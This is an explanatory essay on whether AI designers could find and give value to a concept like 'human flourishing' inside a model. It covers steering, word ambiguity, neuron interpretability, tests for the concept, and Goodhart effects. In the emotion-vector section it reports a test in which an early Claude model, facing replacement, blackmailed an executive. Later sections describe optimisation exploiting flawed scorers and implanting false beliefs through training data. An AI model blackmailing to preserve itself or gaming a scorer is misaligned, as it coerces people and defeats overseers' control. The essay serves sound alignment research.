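GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill a gap in a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it answered no. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages, because the correct answers give a false impression of understanding.

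The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, and the researchers supported this with examples instead of testing people on the same tasks. Plenty of people can define a sonnet but couldn't write one, so failures at writing may reflect a lack of skill, especially in a model that produces a poem one token at a time. Classification errors are more worrying for Byrnes's proposal, since his AI would have to judge which plans lead to human flourishing.

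The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the error rates are probably out of date. The results for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, should stay relevant for longer. The researchers had each model produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then later asked it to judge what it had produced. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement with itself and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. But R1 still misclassified about 23 per cent of the examples, slightly below the average, and failed more of the editing tasks than most models. A model can apply a concept consistently and still draw its boundary in a different place from people, and checking an AI's judgements of flourishing against each other wouldn't reveal the difference.

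Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, looked for such boundaries with questions that nobody would normally ask. A model may have read many times that a car is a vehicle, but it is less likely to have read whether an olive is one. They took categories and members from a classic psychological study, mixed them up, and compared the models' answers with people's. Models counted "words" as vehicles and as clothing, classified several vegetables as fruit, and counted members of other categories as weapons.

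Some of these answers may be less strange than they look, because the models may have applied a different sense of the category from the one people had in mind. People do call words vehicles for ideas, and a botanist would call a cucumber a fruit. Such a mismatch would still be a problem for a designer who gave the AI the word "vehicle" and found that it covered more than expected.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by identifying the thing but not producing its name. Cárdenas Piepereit compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The small models couldn't name some objects from a description, yet they could pick out the right description when they saw the name. One way to tell whether the problem was the concept or the name is to check whether two descriptions of the same object produce similar activity. In Phi-3-mini, the activity was about as similar for objects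 it couldn't name as for objects it could, which suggests that only the name was missing. The results for the other two models were inconclusive or depended on how he analysed them.

### Amplifying a concept is different from valuing it

In many of these experiments, researchers made a concept stronger inside a model to see what would happen. The usual method is to add the concept's direction to the activity:

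new activity = h + α × |h| × u

Here h is the existing activity, |h| is its size, u is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. With α at 0.2, the addition is a fifth as large as the existing activity.

Adding the pattern to a model mostly makes it talk about the concept, as it did when Lindsey added word vectors to Claude. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured the effect on captions for 108 photographs. For each photograph, they chose an object that wasn't in it and added that object's picture direction while Gemma processed the image. The object then appeared in 87 per cent of the captions, up from none. Adding the word direction while Gemma wrote the caption had a smaller effect, putting the object into 5 per cent of captions at a strength of 0.2 and 42 per cent at 0.4.

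But when asked directly whether the object was in the picture, the model said yes only 12 to 19 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent without the addition. Adding a random direction had a similar effect. So the amplified concept readily appeared in what the model wrote but had little effect on its answers about what was in the picture.

Neither result means that the model wanted more pizzas to exist, just as someone who can't stop thinking about spiders doesn't necessarily want more of them. In Byrnes's formula, amplifying a concept is like raising its weight, w, whereas his edit would raise its valence, v. If a concept's valence is 0, increasing its weight from 0.1 to 0.6 doesn't change the score. If its valence is −5, the same increase changes its contribution from −0.5 to −3.

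Constant amplification could even interfere with pursuing a goal. An AI that pursues human flourishing has to notice that the concept is more active when it considers a good plan than when it considers a bad one. If the designers kept the concept strongly active all the time, the two plans would look more alike.

The emotion vectors seem at first to be an exception, because adding them changed what Claude preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and scored each activity with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then added an emotion vector while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, a lead that would give a chess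 player about a 77 per cent chance of winning. The "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

Byrnes's formula suggests an explanation, although he doesn't have a language model in mind. The model already preferred activities that activated "blissful", so adding the vector would have given more weight to a concept that already had a positive value. The formula predicts that the change in score should be proportional to that value. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding an emotion's vector did have a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly that emotion was already associated with the model's preferences. On this reading, adding the vector made some activities seem more blissful without changing the value of bliss.

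Another of their experiments distinguishes acting on an emotion from trying to produce it. They placed an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Across the scenarios they tried, adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail considerably more common, and adding "calm" made it rarer. With "desperate" amplified, the model behaved as a desperate person might, whereas an AI that *valued* desperation would have tried to make other people desperate.

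Amplifying a pattern is therefore a poor test of whether designers should give it a high value. If they amplified their candidate for "human flourishing", the AI might start speaking warmly about good lives even if the pattern represented only the topic of flourishing.

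## When one word has several senses

Even if designers could record what a word means to an AI without also picking up its sound, its speaker or the surrounding conversation, they would still have to find out which of the word's meanings they had recorded. "Happiness" can mean a pleasant feeling or a life that is going well, and in older English it could mean good luck. An AI that valued one of these might do very little to promote the others.

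### Several meanings, or one with blurred edges

Homonyms, which are words with the same form but unrelated meanings, are the easiest to deal with. If an AI that was told to protect "banks" began buying riverside land instead of protecting savings banks, someone would soon notice. None of the words designers are likely to choose has senses this unrelated. "Flourishing" comes closest, since it can mean thriving or waving a sword, but both senses grew out of a word for blossoming.

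Polysemy is more dangerous because the senses are related, and the wrong sense often gives the right answer. People whose lives are going well tend to feel good, so an AI that valued only the feeling might pass many tests before it encountered a case of one without the other.

A vague word may have only one sense, but nobody can say exactly where it stops applying. For example, no exact number of cheerful days a month separates happy people from the rest. Vagueness alone does less damage than ambiguity, because the designers have found the right concept and can expect trouble mainly in borderline cases.

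When people disagree about a word, it can be hard to tell whether the word is vague or ambiguous. Suppose two people list the vegetables in a shop. If they share a criterion but one is stricter, everything on the stricter person's list will also be on the other's. If each list contains things the other lacks, they are probably using different criteria. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, statistically separated the two kinds of disagreement in data on eight everyday categories. For most of them, people fell into subgroups with different criteria. The subgroups differed subtly, each stressing a different aspect of the same category, so an AI designer could easily mistake this for vagueness.

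Some disagreements would remain however carefully people clarified their terms. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested" concepts, such as art and democracy, whose users agree that the thing is valuable but keep arguing about what it requires. "Flourishing" seems to be one of these. A monk and a professional footballer might both want to flourish but disagree about almost every example of it. An AI could learn both sides of the argument, but if its designers averaged recordings from both, the main thing the recordings shared might be approval.

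| Word | Senses | Unclear edge | What people argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| happiness | pleasant feeling; a life going well; good luck | how cheerful is cheerful enough | whether a wicked person can have it |
| flourishing | thriving, said of people, plants or firms; waving something about | how well someone has to be doing | what a good life contains |
| human | belonging to the species; humane; fallible | embryos, extinct relatives, minds copied onto computers | who deserves the protection the word brings |
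| good | morally right; suited to a purpose; at least ("a good mile") | where adequate becomes good | nearly everything |

"Good" is a particularly poor choice because, as the philosopher Peter Geach pointed out in 1956, its meaning depends on the noun that follows. Sharpness makes a knife good but not a pillow, so knowing that something is good tells you very little about it until you know what it is. Recordings of "good knife", "good pillow" and "good person" might share little except approval.

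### A job or an ideal

A word can also describe a person by what they do or by the ideal behind it. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed in 2013 that some concepts do both, and called them *dual-character concepts*. Their main example was "scientist". *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett, 2023) describes the experiment behind the idea. Participants read about George, who runs studies and analyses data for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. On the whole, they leaned towards agreeing both that George is a scientist in a sense and that ultimately he is not truly one.

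Other words produced a different pattern. Participants were willing to call someone a pharmacist if she filled prescriptions and warned customers about dangerous combinations of drugs but cared only about the pay. They mostly denied that an animal with a zebra's stripes and a donkey's DNA was a zebra. Knobe and his colleagues concluded that "scientist" has two criteria for membership, a set of concrete activities and an abstract value, the pursuit of knowledge.

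Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual-character concepts form a special class. In a story from one of their experiments, a translator writes a table of contents with the wrong titles and the wrong page numbers. "Table of contents" was on the original list of ordinary terms, yet with new stories like this one, participants again leaned towards agreeing both that "there is a sense in which" the term applies (an average of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100) and that it doesn't truly apply (62). Conversely, participants simply called a quarrelsome soldier with a poor sense of direction a soldier, although "soldier" was on the dual-character list.

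A third experiment kept the original stories but changed who was asking. In one, Greg paints whatever is in fashion, purely for money. Participants considered whether he was an artist when the question came up either among artists gossiping in a café or among tax lawyers deciding which of them should take him as a client. The setting changed the pattern of answers. This supports Phillips and Plunkett's view, which may well be right, that the flexibility comes from how people use words in general rather than from a few unusual concepts. Designers would face the same difficulty either way, since a recording made in the café could lead to a different standard from one made at the law firm.

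The encyclopedia entry *Dual-character concept* lists "human being" among the concepts that researchers have classed as dual-character. A torturer belongs to the species, but people call him inhuman. Speeches about humanity usually concern compassion and dignity, so designers who recorded "human" from speeches might get the ideal rather than the species. An AI that valued humans in that sense might care less about cruel people, or about people too ill to show much compassion.

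Even words for natural substances may have two standards. Putnam's story about XYZ assumes that hidden chemistry settles what counts as water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people use two opposing criteria, only one of which is hidden structure, and that context affects which way they classify a liquid. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (2025) adds that people's idea of water varies with their expertise in chemistry. If "human" works the same way, a human mind running on a computer might count as human by how it thinks and talks, but not by what it is made of.

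### Happiness as luck, feeling and virtue

In *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (2013), Oishi, Graham and colleagues collected dictionary definitions of happiness from 30 nations. In 24 of them, the definition included luck or good fortune. The Norwegian word *lykke*, for instance, covers destiny, luck, good living conditions and a deep, lasting feeling of enjoyment. The definitions from the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India and Kenya didn't mention luck. Definitions differed even between countries that share a language, since the Australian dictionary included luck and the American one didn't.

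In American English, "happy" also used to mean fortunate. Every early edition of Webster's dictionary that the researchers found, starting with 1850, mentioned luck, fortune or fate, and the 1961 edition marked "good fortune" as archaic. Usage had changed earlier. In American books, "happy nation" appeared nearly three times as often as "happy person" before 1920, but "happy person" was more than five times as common afterward. When President Madison spoke in 1812 of the "happy condition of our country", he meant cheap food and high wages, not the mood of the citizens.

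The figure of 24 nations depends partly on the researchers' decision to count favourable circumstances as a form of luck. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* reports that dictionaries from its own set of countries refer mostly to feelings such as joy and contentment. But both studies found more than one sense, so although recordings in other languages would help to cancel the sound of "happiness", they might also bring in more of the "luck" sense.

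People also distinguish between feeling happy and having a good life. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes an experiment by the philosopher Dan Haybron about a man who believes that everything in his life is going well when it is actually going catastrophically badly. People said that he was happy but didn't have well-being. An AI that had learned what "happiness" means from these people, and valued happiness in that sense, would have no reason to tell him the truth.

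Whether happiness also requires being a decent person is less clear. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues told participants about a nurse named Sarah who enjoys her work, rarely feels sad and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version, she gives sick children vitamins. In the other, she gives them vitamins laced with pesticide and likes to think about it as she falls asleep. Across this story and two others, the average happiness rating was 6.34 out of 7 among participants who read about a good person and 5.44 among those who read about a bad one. Happiness researchers showed the same effect. Later experiments in the series found no such effect on judgements of similar emotions, and *True Happiness* concludes that moral value is part of the ordinary concept of happiness.

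In their draft reply, *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) point out that 5.44 is well above the middle of the scale, so people still called the poisoner happy. They suspect that participants didn't quite believe she was serene and assumed that something was wrong underneath. The original researchers had excluded anyone who denied that the character felt good, but a person can accept that she felt good and still suspect hidden turmoil. Kneer and Haybron think that ordinary usage is divided and that many people mean nothing moral by "happy". On either reading, the moral element is fairly small, so an AI that valued happiness in the ordinary sense would have little objection to contented poisoners as such.

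### One rich concept or several linked ones

Philosophers and linguists disagree about what a polysemous word corresponds to in the mind. Much of the argument concerns *copredication*, where a sentence uses a word once for two senses. "The school has a leaking roof and expelled two pupils" sounds normal, although "school" refers to both a building and an institution. But "The bank was muddy and raised its interest rates" sounds like a joke.

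On one account, "school" expresses a single concept with several aspects, including a building, an organisation and the people in it. Each part of the sentence selects the aspect it needs. This easily explains why one mention of the school is enough. It is harder to say what sort of thing the concept stands for, since a school can move to a new building and remain the same school. Noam Chomsky gave the example of a sentence saying that London is so polluted that it should be destroyed and rebuilt a hundred miles away. That sentence makes sense, even though no ordinary physical object could survive being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere.

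On the other account, the mind has several linked concepts. The word activates all of them to some extent, and the context strengthens one. This fits the fact that some combinations of related senses sound wrong, as in "The newspaper blew off the table and sacked its editor." If "newspaper" expressed one rich concept, this sentence should sound as natural as the one about the school. Defenders of the single concept can reply that some aspects of a concept are harder to access together than others. Both accounts can fit most of the examples, so copredication alone is unlikely to decide between them.

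The test gives a mixed result for happiness. "Her happiness lasted forty years and was plain in her face that morning" seems acceptable, which suggests that the feeling and the good life are closely connected. "The child and the coincidence were both happy" sounds like a joke, so luck is probably a separate sense for English speakers today.

Byrnes's edit faces a different problem under each account. If there is one rich concept, the designers can find the single pattern he needs, but giving it a high value would give value to every aspect of the concept. The AI could then pursue whichever aspect was easiest to achieve, which would probably be pleasant feeling. If there are several linked concepts, the designers could in principle give value to the right one alone. But they would first have to separate it from the others that the word activates, and some of the value might spread along the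 links, as the Russian schoolchildren's reaction spread from "cat" to "dog".

### What an average of three senses would value

An invented example shows what can go wrong if the senses have separate patterns. Suppose designers record an AI each time it hears "happiness". In 70 per cent of the recordings the word means a pleasant feeling (F), in 20 per cent a life going well (L), and in 10 per cent good luck (G). Suppose also that the three patterns are equally strong and at right angles to each other. The average is then

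v = 0.7F + 0.2L + 0.1G

The length of v is √(0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.73. Dividing each weight by this length gives a cosine of 0.95 with pleasant feeling, 0.27 with a life going well and 0.14 with luck.

If the designers wanted the AI to care about how people's lives go, this direction is mostly wrong, though they would be pleased with it if they tested it on clips of cheerful people. A thought that activates only F scores 0.7 and one that activates only L scores 0.2, so pleasant feeling counts 3.5 times as much as how well a life goes. A plan to keep everyone contented with a drug activates F at 1 and L at 0, so it scores 0.7. A plan that gives people good work, friends and health, with the usual amount of worry, might activate F at 0.5 and L at 1. That plan would score only 0.55, so the AI would choose the drug.

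More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same average. The weights in that average reflect how often people use each sense, not how much it matters. Weighting the three senses equally would produce a direction whose cosine with each sense is 0.58, and luck would count as much as a good life.

The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that the senses have nothing in common, and real senses usually do. If the patterns for F and L had a cosine of 0.5, the average would have a cosine of 0.97 with F and 0.67 with L. Pleasant feeling would then score only about one and a half times as high as a life going well. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much the senses overlap inside the particular AI, which its designers would have to measure.

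### Ambiguous words and neurons with several jobs

A language model starts with the same list of numbers for "happy" wherever the word appears, and attention heads then add information from the surrounding text. By the later layers, the model's activity for "happy" can differ depending on whether the preceding sentence was about childhood or luck.

But most language models read from left to right, so a model's activity at "happy" in "a happy accident" can't reflect the sense that "accident" reveals. A designer would do better to record the activity after the end of the phrase, as the Concept Lens method does. Lindsey's prompt, "Tell me about" followed by a word, supplies almost no context and probably elicits the model's default sense of that word.

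Individual neurons can also respond to several things, and researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. This is a separate problem from polysemous words, despite the similar name. "Happiness" could have three senses that activate three different neurons, each of which responds only to that sense. A single neuron could also respond to both cats and cars, although neither word is ambiguous.

For years, many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts together because they have too few neurons. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. He now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

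A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He also describes how a neuron's job can grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

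He warns against taking the 90 per cent too literally, since it depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, much as the hippocampal neuron for Jennifer Aniston responded to her co-star. The size of the network may matter too. Among the image networks he trained, small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. A small AI might likewise have a single unit for all sorts of happiness, while a larger one might have separate units for different sorts.

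*Media Monitor* also reports two doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So even if most neurons have one function, a thought about happiness may involve a great many of them.

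Other work supports part of Cammarata's view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe what a model is doing about as concisely with neurons as with the patterns they extract using a separate trained network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, examined both what makes a neuron active and what it adds to a model's output. They reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

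A neuron with one job may still not represent one concept. For example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when the model is recalling a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is recalling who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron consistently adds the same name, but the name has two unrelated referents. A neuron that added "happy" to sentences about cheerful children and fortunate accidents would look just as consistent, even though the word has a different sense in each case.

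It may be possible to separate such cases by looking at what activates the neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, sort the small circuits that drive a neuron into groups they call modes. One neuron that mostly concerned Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The same approach might show that different circuits lead to the word "happiness" when it means luck and when it means a feeling.

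### Differences between speakers

Designers also have to decide whose sense of a word they want. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Participants answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so they weren't guessing.

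The researchers then sorted people into groups whose answers were similar enough to count as one version of a concept. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept, and they estimated that the wider population has more. Two people picked at random had about a 14 to 70 per cent chance of sharing a version, depending on the animal. For politicians the chance was 13 to 33 per cent. Whatever the true level of agreement, participants mostly guessed that about two-thirds of other people would answer as they had, even when almost nobody did.

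The experiment measured what people associate with a word, and for animals that seldom affects what the word refers to. Two people who disagree about whether penguins resemble whales would still point to the same birds at the zoo. People can't point to flourishing in the same way, so differences in what they associate with the word could easily become differences about which lives count as flourishing. Marti and colleagues didn't test words like this, but they found more variety for politicians than for animals, which suggests that people agree less when opinions and values are involved.

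A team labelling videos for Byrnes's detector might therefore disagree about what "flourishing" means without realising it. They could check by having everyone label the same hundred clips before combining any labels. If the labels differed, Verheyen and Storms's distinction would help show whether some members were merely stricter or had a different idea of a good life.

### Keeping the senses apart

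The simplest remedy is to record the word only in sentences that allow one sense of it. "She had a happy life, though she was often in pain" rules out the sense of constant pleasant feeling, while "happy" in "by a happy chance" means lucky. A definition also works if its own words have only one sense.

Ambiguity even offers an advantage. If designers compare two senses of the same word, its sound cancels, as it can't when they compare clips with and without the word. Using W for the word form again,

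(L + W) − (G + W) = L − G

The result contains no trace of the word "happiness", but it gives luck a negative value. That may be tolerable, since an AI that preferred good lives to depend less on luck would not be very strange. Subtracting pleasant feeling would be a bad mistake, because the result would be L − F. A plan that made people's lives go well and also made them feel good would score 1 − 1 = 0, so the AI would prefer people to live well without enjoying it.

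Sentences chosen by hand cover only the senses the designers have thought of. To find the others, they could collect thousands of uses of a word, group the AI's activity by similarity, and read examples from each group. Marti and colleagues grouped people's answers with a method that would suit this task because it doesn't need to know the number of groups beforehand. It prefers few groups but accepts a new one if the data fit badly without it. With their settings, the chance that the next case starts a new group, before anyone looks at how well it fits, is

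1 / (n + 1)

where n is the number of cases already sorted. After 99 uses of "happiness", a new group begins with a chance of 1 in 100, while an existing group with 70 members begins with 70 in 100. The fit then changes these odds. A rare sense needs a distinctive pattern to get a group of its own, so the method could miss one that differs only slightly from a common sense.

The researchers also borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. In its simplest form,

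total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of groups found, f₁ is the number with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 200 uses of a word fall into six groups, of which three have one member and one has two. The estimate is 6 + 0.995 × 9/2, or between ten and eleven senses, so the designers should keep looking for more. But the groups may reflect something other than sense. For example, uses of "happiness" in greeting cards might form a group because greeting cards resemble each other.

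Designers could also coin a new word and train the AI on it. This method, called *neologism learning*, changes only the list of numbers that represents the new word and leaves the rest of the network as it was. The word can therefore work only through what the model has already learned, which suits the designers' purpose. Unlike "happiness," it has also never meant "luck." *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* reports that a model can learn several new words together, so designers might coin one for each sense of "happiness" and choose examples that distinguish the senses.

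The model can then describe its new word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a word trained on very short answers. When the researchers asked Gemma-3-4B for synonyms, it gave "lack", which they at first took for a failure. Then they asked the model for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, and it replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The synonym worked better than "single-sentence", the description the researchers would have chosen. They call this check *plug-in evaluation*, because it plugs the model's own description into a prompt to see whether it has the same effect as the new word.

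The result is encouraging, since the model had learned something about the concept that its trainers had missed, but it is also a warning, because someone who read only the word "lack" would have had no idea what effect the word had. Nobody yet knows when models can describe their new words accurately. A new word also picks up whatever its examples have in common. If everyone in the examples of good lives is smiling, the word will also mean pleasant feeling. The designers would need to include a widow in mourning whose life is still going well, and contrast her with someone like Haybron's contented man, whose life is falling apart.

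## Checking that the right concept was found

Before anyone edited the AI's values, Byrnes wanted the designers to study when the candidate neurons are active and what they connect to. He didn't list situations to try, but a list is fairly easy to draw up, because a pattern that represents the phrase should respond to different situations from one that represents the thing the phrase refers to.

### Situations that separate the candidates

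The four candidates in the table are the word form, talk about flourishing, the topic, and people actually flourishing. The last column is about what the AI believes, because no pattern in its network can respond to a fact the AI doesn't know. "Yes" means the pattern should be active.

| Situation | Word form | Talk | Topic | Flourishing, as the AI believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sees a village where people live well, and nobody mentions it | no | no | weak | yes |
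| During a famine, a politician promises "human flourishing" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A teacher says that "human flourishing" has sixteen letters | yes | weak | weak | no |
| The politician promises "people living well" instead | no | yes | yes | no |
| He makes the promise in French | no | yes | yes | no |
| A guard meets "a human flourishing a sword" | yes | no | no | no |
| A doctor says there is no human flourishing in the village | yes | yes | yes | no |
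| A novel describes a happy town without using the phrase | no | yes | yes | no |
| A false report says "human flourishing" has returned, and the AI believes it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The AI hears the same report after learning that it is false | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The AI works out from death records that a village is in trouble | no | no | yes | no |

The synonym, the French speech and the sword identify a pattern that responds to the word form rather than the concept. In practice, responses come in degrees. If the pattern's activity is 2.0 when the politician says "human flourishing" and 0.9 when he says "people living well", more than half of the response depends on the exact phrase.

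Talk about flourishing is harder to separate from the topic itself, because talking about flourishing also raises the topic. Only the death records clearly distinguish the two, because there the AI is thinking about how people live while nobody is speaking or writing about it.

The two versions of the false report are the best test of the last column because their words are identical, so a difference in response can't come from their sound or subject. It could still come from the AI's reaction to being lied to, so the designers should also try a true report that the AI at first disbelieves.

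Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar pair of messages in their study of emotion vectors. The user said that a ten-year marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words. In the model's late layers, the emotional context affected activity over those shared words. But the difference in the "happy" vector was much clearer just before the reply, so some of it may have come from the model preparing a suitable answer.

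A pattern that was never active would match the last column in nine of the eleven rows. The designers therefore need many more cases in which people are flourishing, and these should look as different from each other as possible.

### What the table leaves mixed together

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a researcher looking for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If the researcher uses only a variety that turns red as it ripens, activity that represents redness will look like activity that represents ripeness. Using a variety that can be ripe while green would reveal the mistake.

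They measure how much a response reveals about a feature with

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature s, and I(s; r) is how much of that uncertainty disappears when the researcher knows the response r. Suppose half of the designers' clips show people who are flourishing, and the pattern they have found responds only to smiles. If everyone who is flourishing smiles and nobody else does, the pattern's sensitivity to flourishing is a perfect 1. If 80 per cent of the flourishing people smile and 20 per cent of the others do, it is 0.28. If smiles are equally common in both groups, it is 0.

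The designers can vary smiles, wealth and sunshine this way once they have thought of them. Approval is harder to vary, because whenever the AI believes that people are flourishing, it probably also believes that most observers would say so. To separate the two, the designers need an example of a life that is going well although nearly everyone disapproves of it, and they may not agree on one.

### Changing the pattern to see what follows

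A pattern might give the right response in every row of the table and still play no part in the AI's reasoning. *Use and usability* (2026) explains that, to show an animal uses some neural activity, neuroscientists sometimes require that changing the activity changes what the animal perceives and that blocking it impairs the animal's perception. Even these results don't settle what the activity represents. For example, researchers found the neurons that frogs use to detect prey, but they still debate exactly what those neurons represent. Checking the concept therefore requires both the table and causal tests.

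An early test of this kind on a language model used Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used a probe to read the state of each square from the model's activity, but the probe might have computed the board from information the model did not use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that the researchers changed the activity that seemed to represent the board, and the effect on the model's output showed that it was using what the probe had found.

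Lovering and Pavlick had less success in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022). They used five image networks and invented words, such as "dax", for pictures that each combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline. The networks' representations were enough to label about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly. Detectors trained on some combinations usually recognised the same properties in others, and the researchers could mostly erase one property without damaging the rest.

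Even after layout was erased, the classifier that chose the words could still distinguish words that differed only in layout, far more often than by chance. It was apparently using something the detectors had missed, perhaps because the erasing tool removed only the most prominent direction for each property. Designers who made the same mistake would give a high value to a pattern that the AI doesn't use when it judges how people are doing.

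More recent work tests whether a change inside a model affects what it takes to be true or only what it says. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model believe false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked the model about cakes, then had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out. They also had another model argue with it for several turns.

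Prompting the model to believe a false fact affected its work on these tasks, but the model dropped the belief when challenged. Training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true usually produced a belief that survived, unless the fact was absurd. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Precise edits to particular associations inside the network did badly throughout. This is discouraging for Byrnes's plan, which depends on a precise edit, although his edit would change a value rather than a fact.

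The designers could test "human flourishing" in a similar way. They would strengthen the candidate pattern while the AI considers a town, then ask it questions that don't mention flourishing. If the pattern represents people flourishing, the AI should expect fewer residents to move away and more to attend choir practice. If it represents talk about flourishing, the AI should expect more speeches from the mayor. If the AI describes the town more warmly but makes the same predictions, the pattern probably affects only what the AI says. A pattern that represents wealth would produce some of the same predictions as one that represents flourishing, so the designers should include questions whose answers would differ between the two, such as how many residents have a friend they can confide in.

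### When the AI looks for the best match

The designers can test only situations they have thought of. An AI that values a pattern will look for the plan that activates that pattern most strongly, and this plan may be unlike anything the designers tested. Byrnes, for example, imagines an endless game of *The Sims* replacing humanity. His argument that an AI wouldn't deceive itself doesn't help here, because this AI would be right about how well its plan matches the concept.

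*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with only three options, relabelled here as plans. Each plan's score is 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature that appeals to the scorer.

| Plan | How often it comes up | True quality | Irrelevant appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
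| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score correctly ranks A above B, and A and B make up 98 per cent of the plans anyone would see. Designers who checked 20 plans at random would have a 67 per cent chance of never seeing C, but an AI that chooses the highest-scoring plan will always choose C.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measured the effect by generating many answers and keeping the one that a learned checker rated highest. The true quality of the chosen answer rose with up to about 512 answers, then fell to 0.10 with 2,048, even though the checker's rating kept rising. When the answer was chosen using a reliable test that executed the answers, quality kept rising and reached 0.83.

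This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the amount of damage depends on extreme cases. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus some error. The plans with the highest scores will mostly be good if extremely good plans are more common than extremely large errors. If the errors are more common, a high score is mostly a sign of error, and searching harder becomes useless or even harmful. Nobody knows which is true of "human flourishing", but there may be a limit to how well a person's life can go, while an AI could keep inventing simulated people who fit its concept better.

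A milder search can do some good. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a small Google model for withdrawing or correcting its false claims. When the probes also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the rate of false claims fell by 58 per cent. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with. The rest came from the corrections, mostly because the model made fewer mistakes later in an answer after correcting earlier ones.

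The probes read the activity of the original model, which training didn't change, so the new model couldn't earn reward by rearranging its own representations. Byrnes's AI wouldn't have this protection, because its value function would read a world model that keeps learning.

### When the concept moves

Learning can change which pattern represents flourishing while the value function keeps responding to the old one. Suppose each day's learning turns the concept's direction by one degree, always at right angles to the previous turns. After n days, its cosine with the original direction is

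(cos 1°)ⁿ

which is 0.86 after 1,000 days and 0.22 after 10,000. If every turn went the same way, the new direction would be at right angles to the old one after only 90 days. Byrnes worries that a frozen detector could eventually come to respond to something quite random, such as paperclips.

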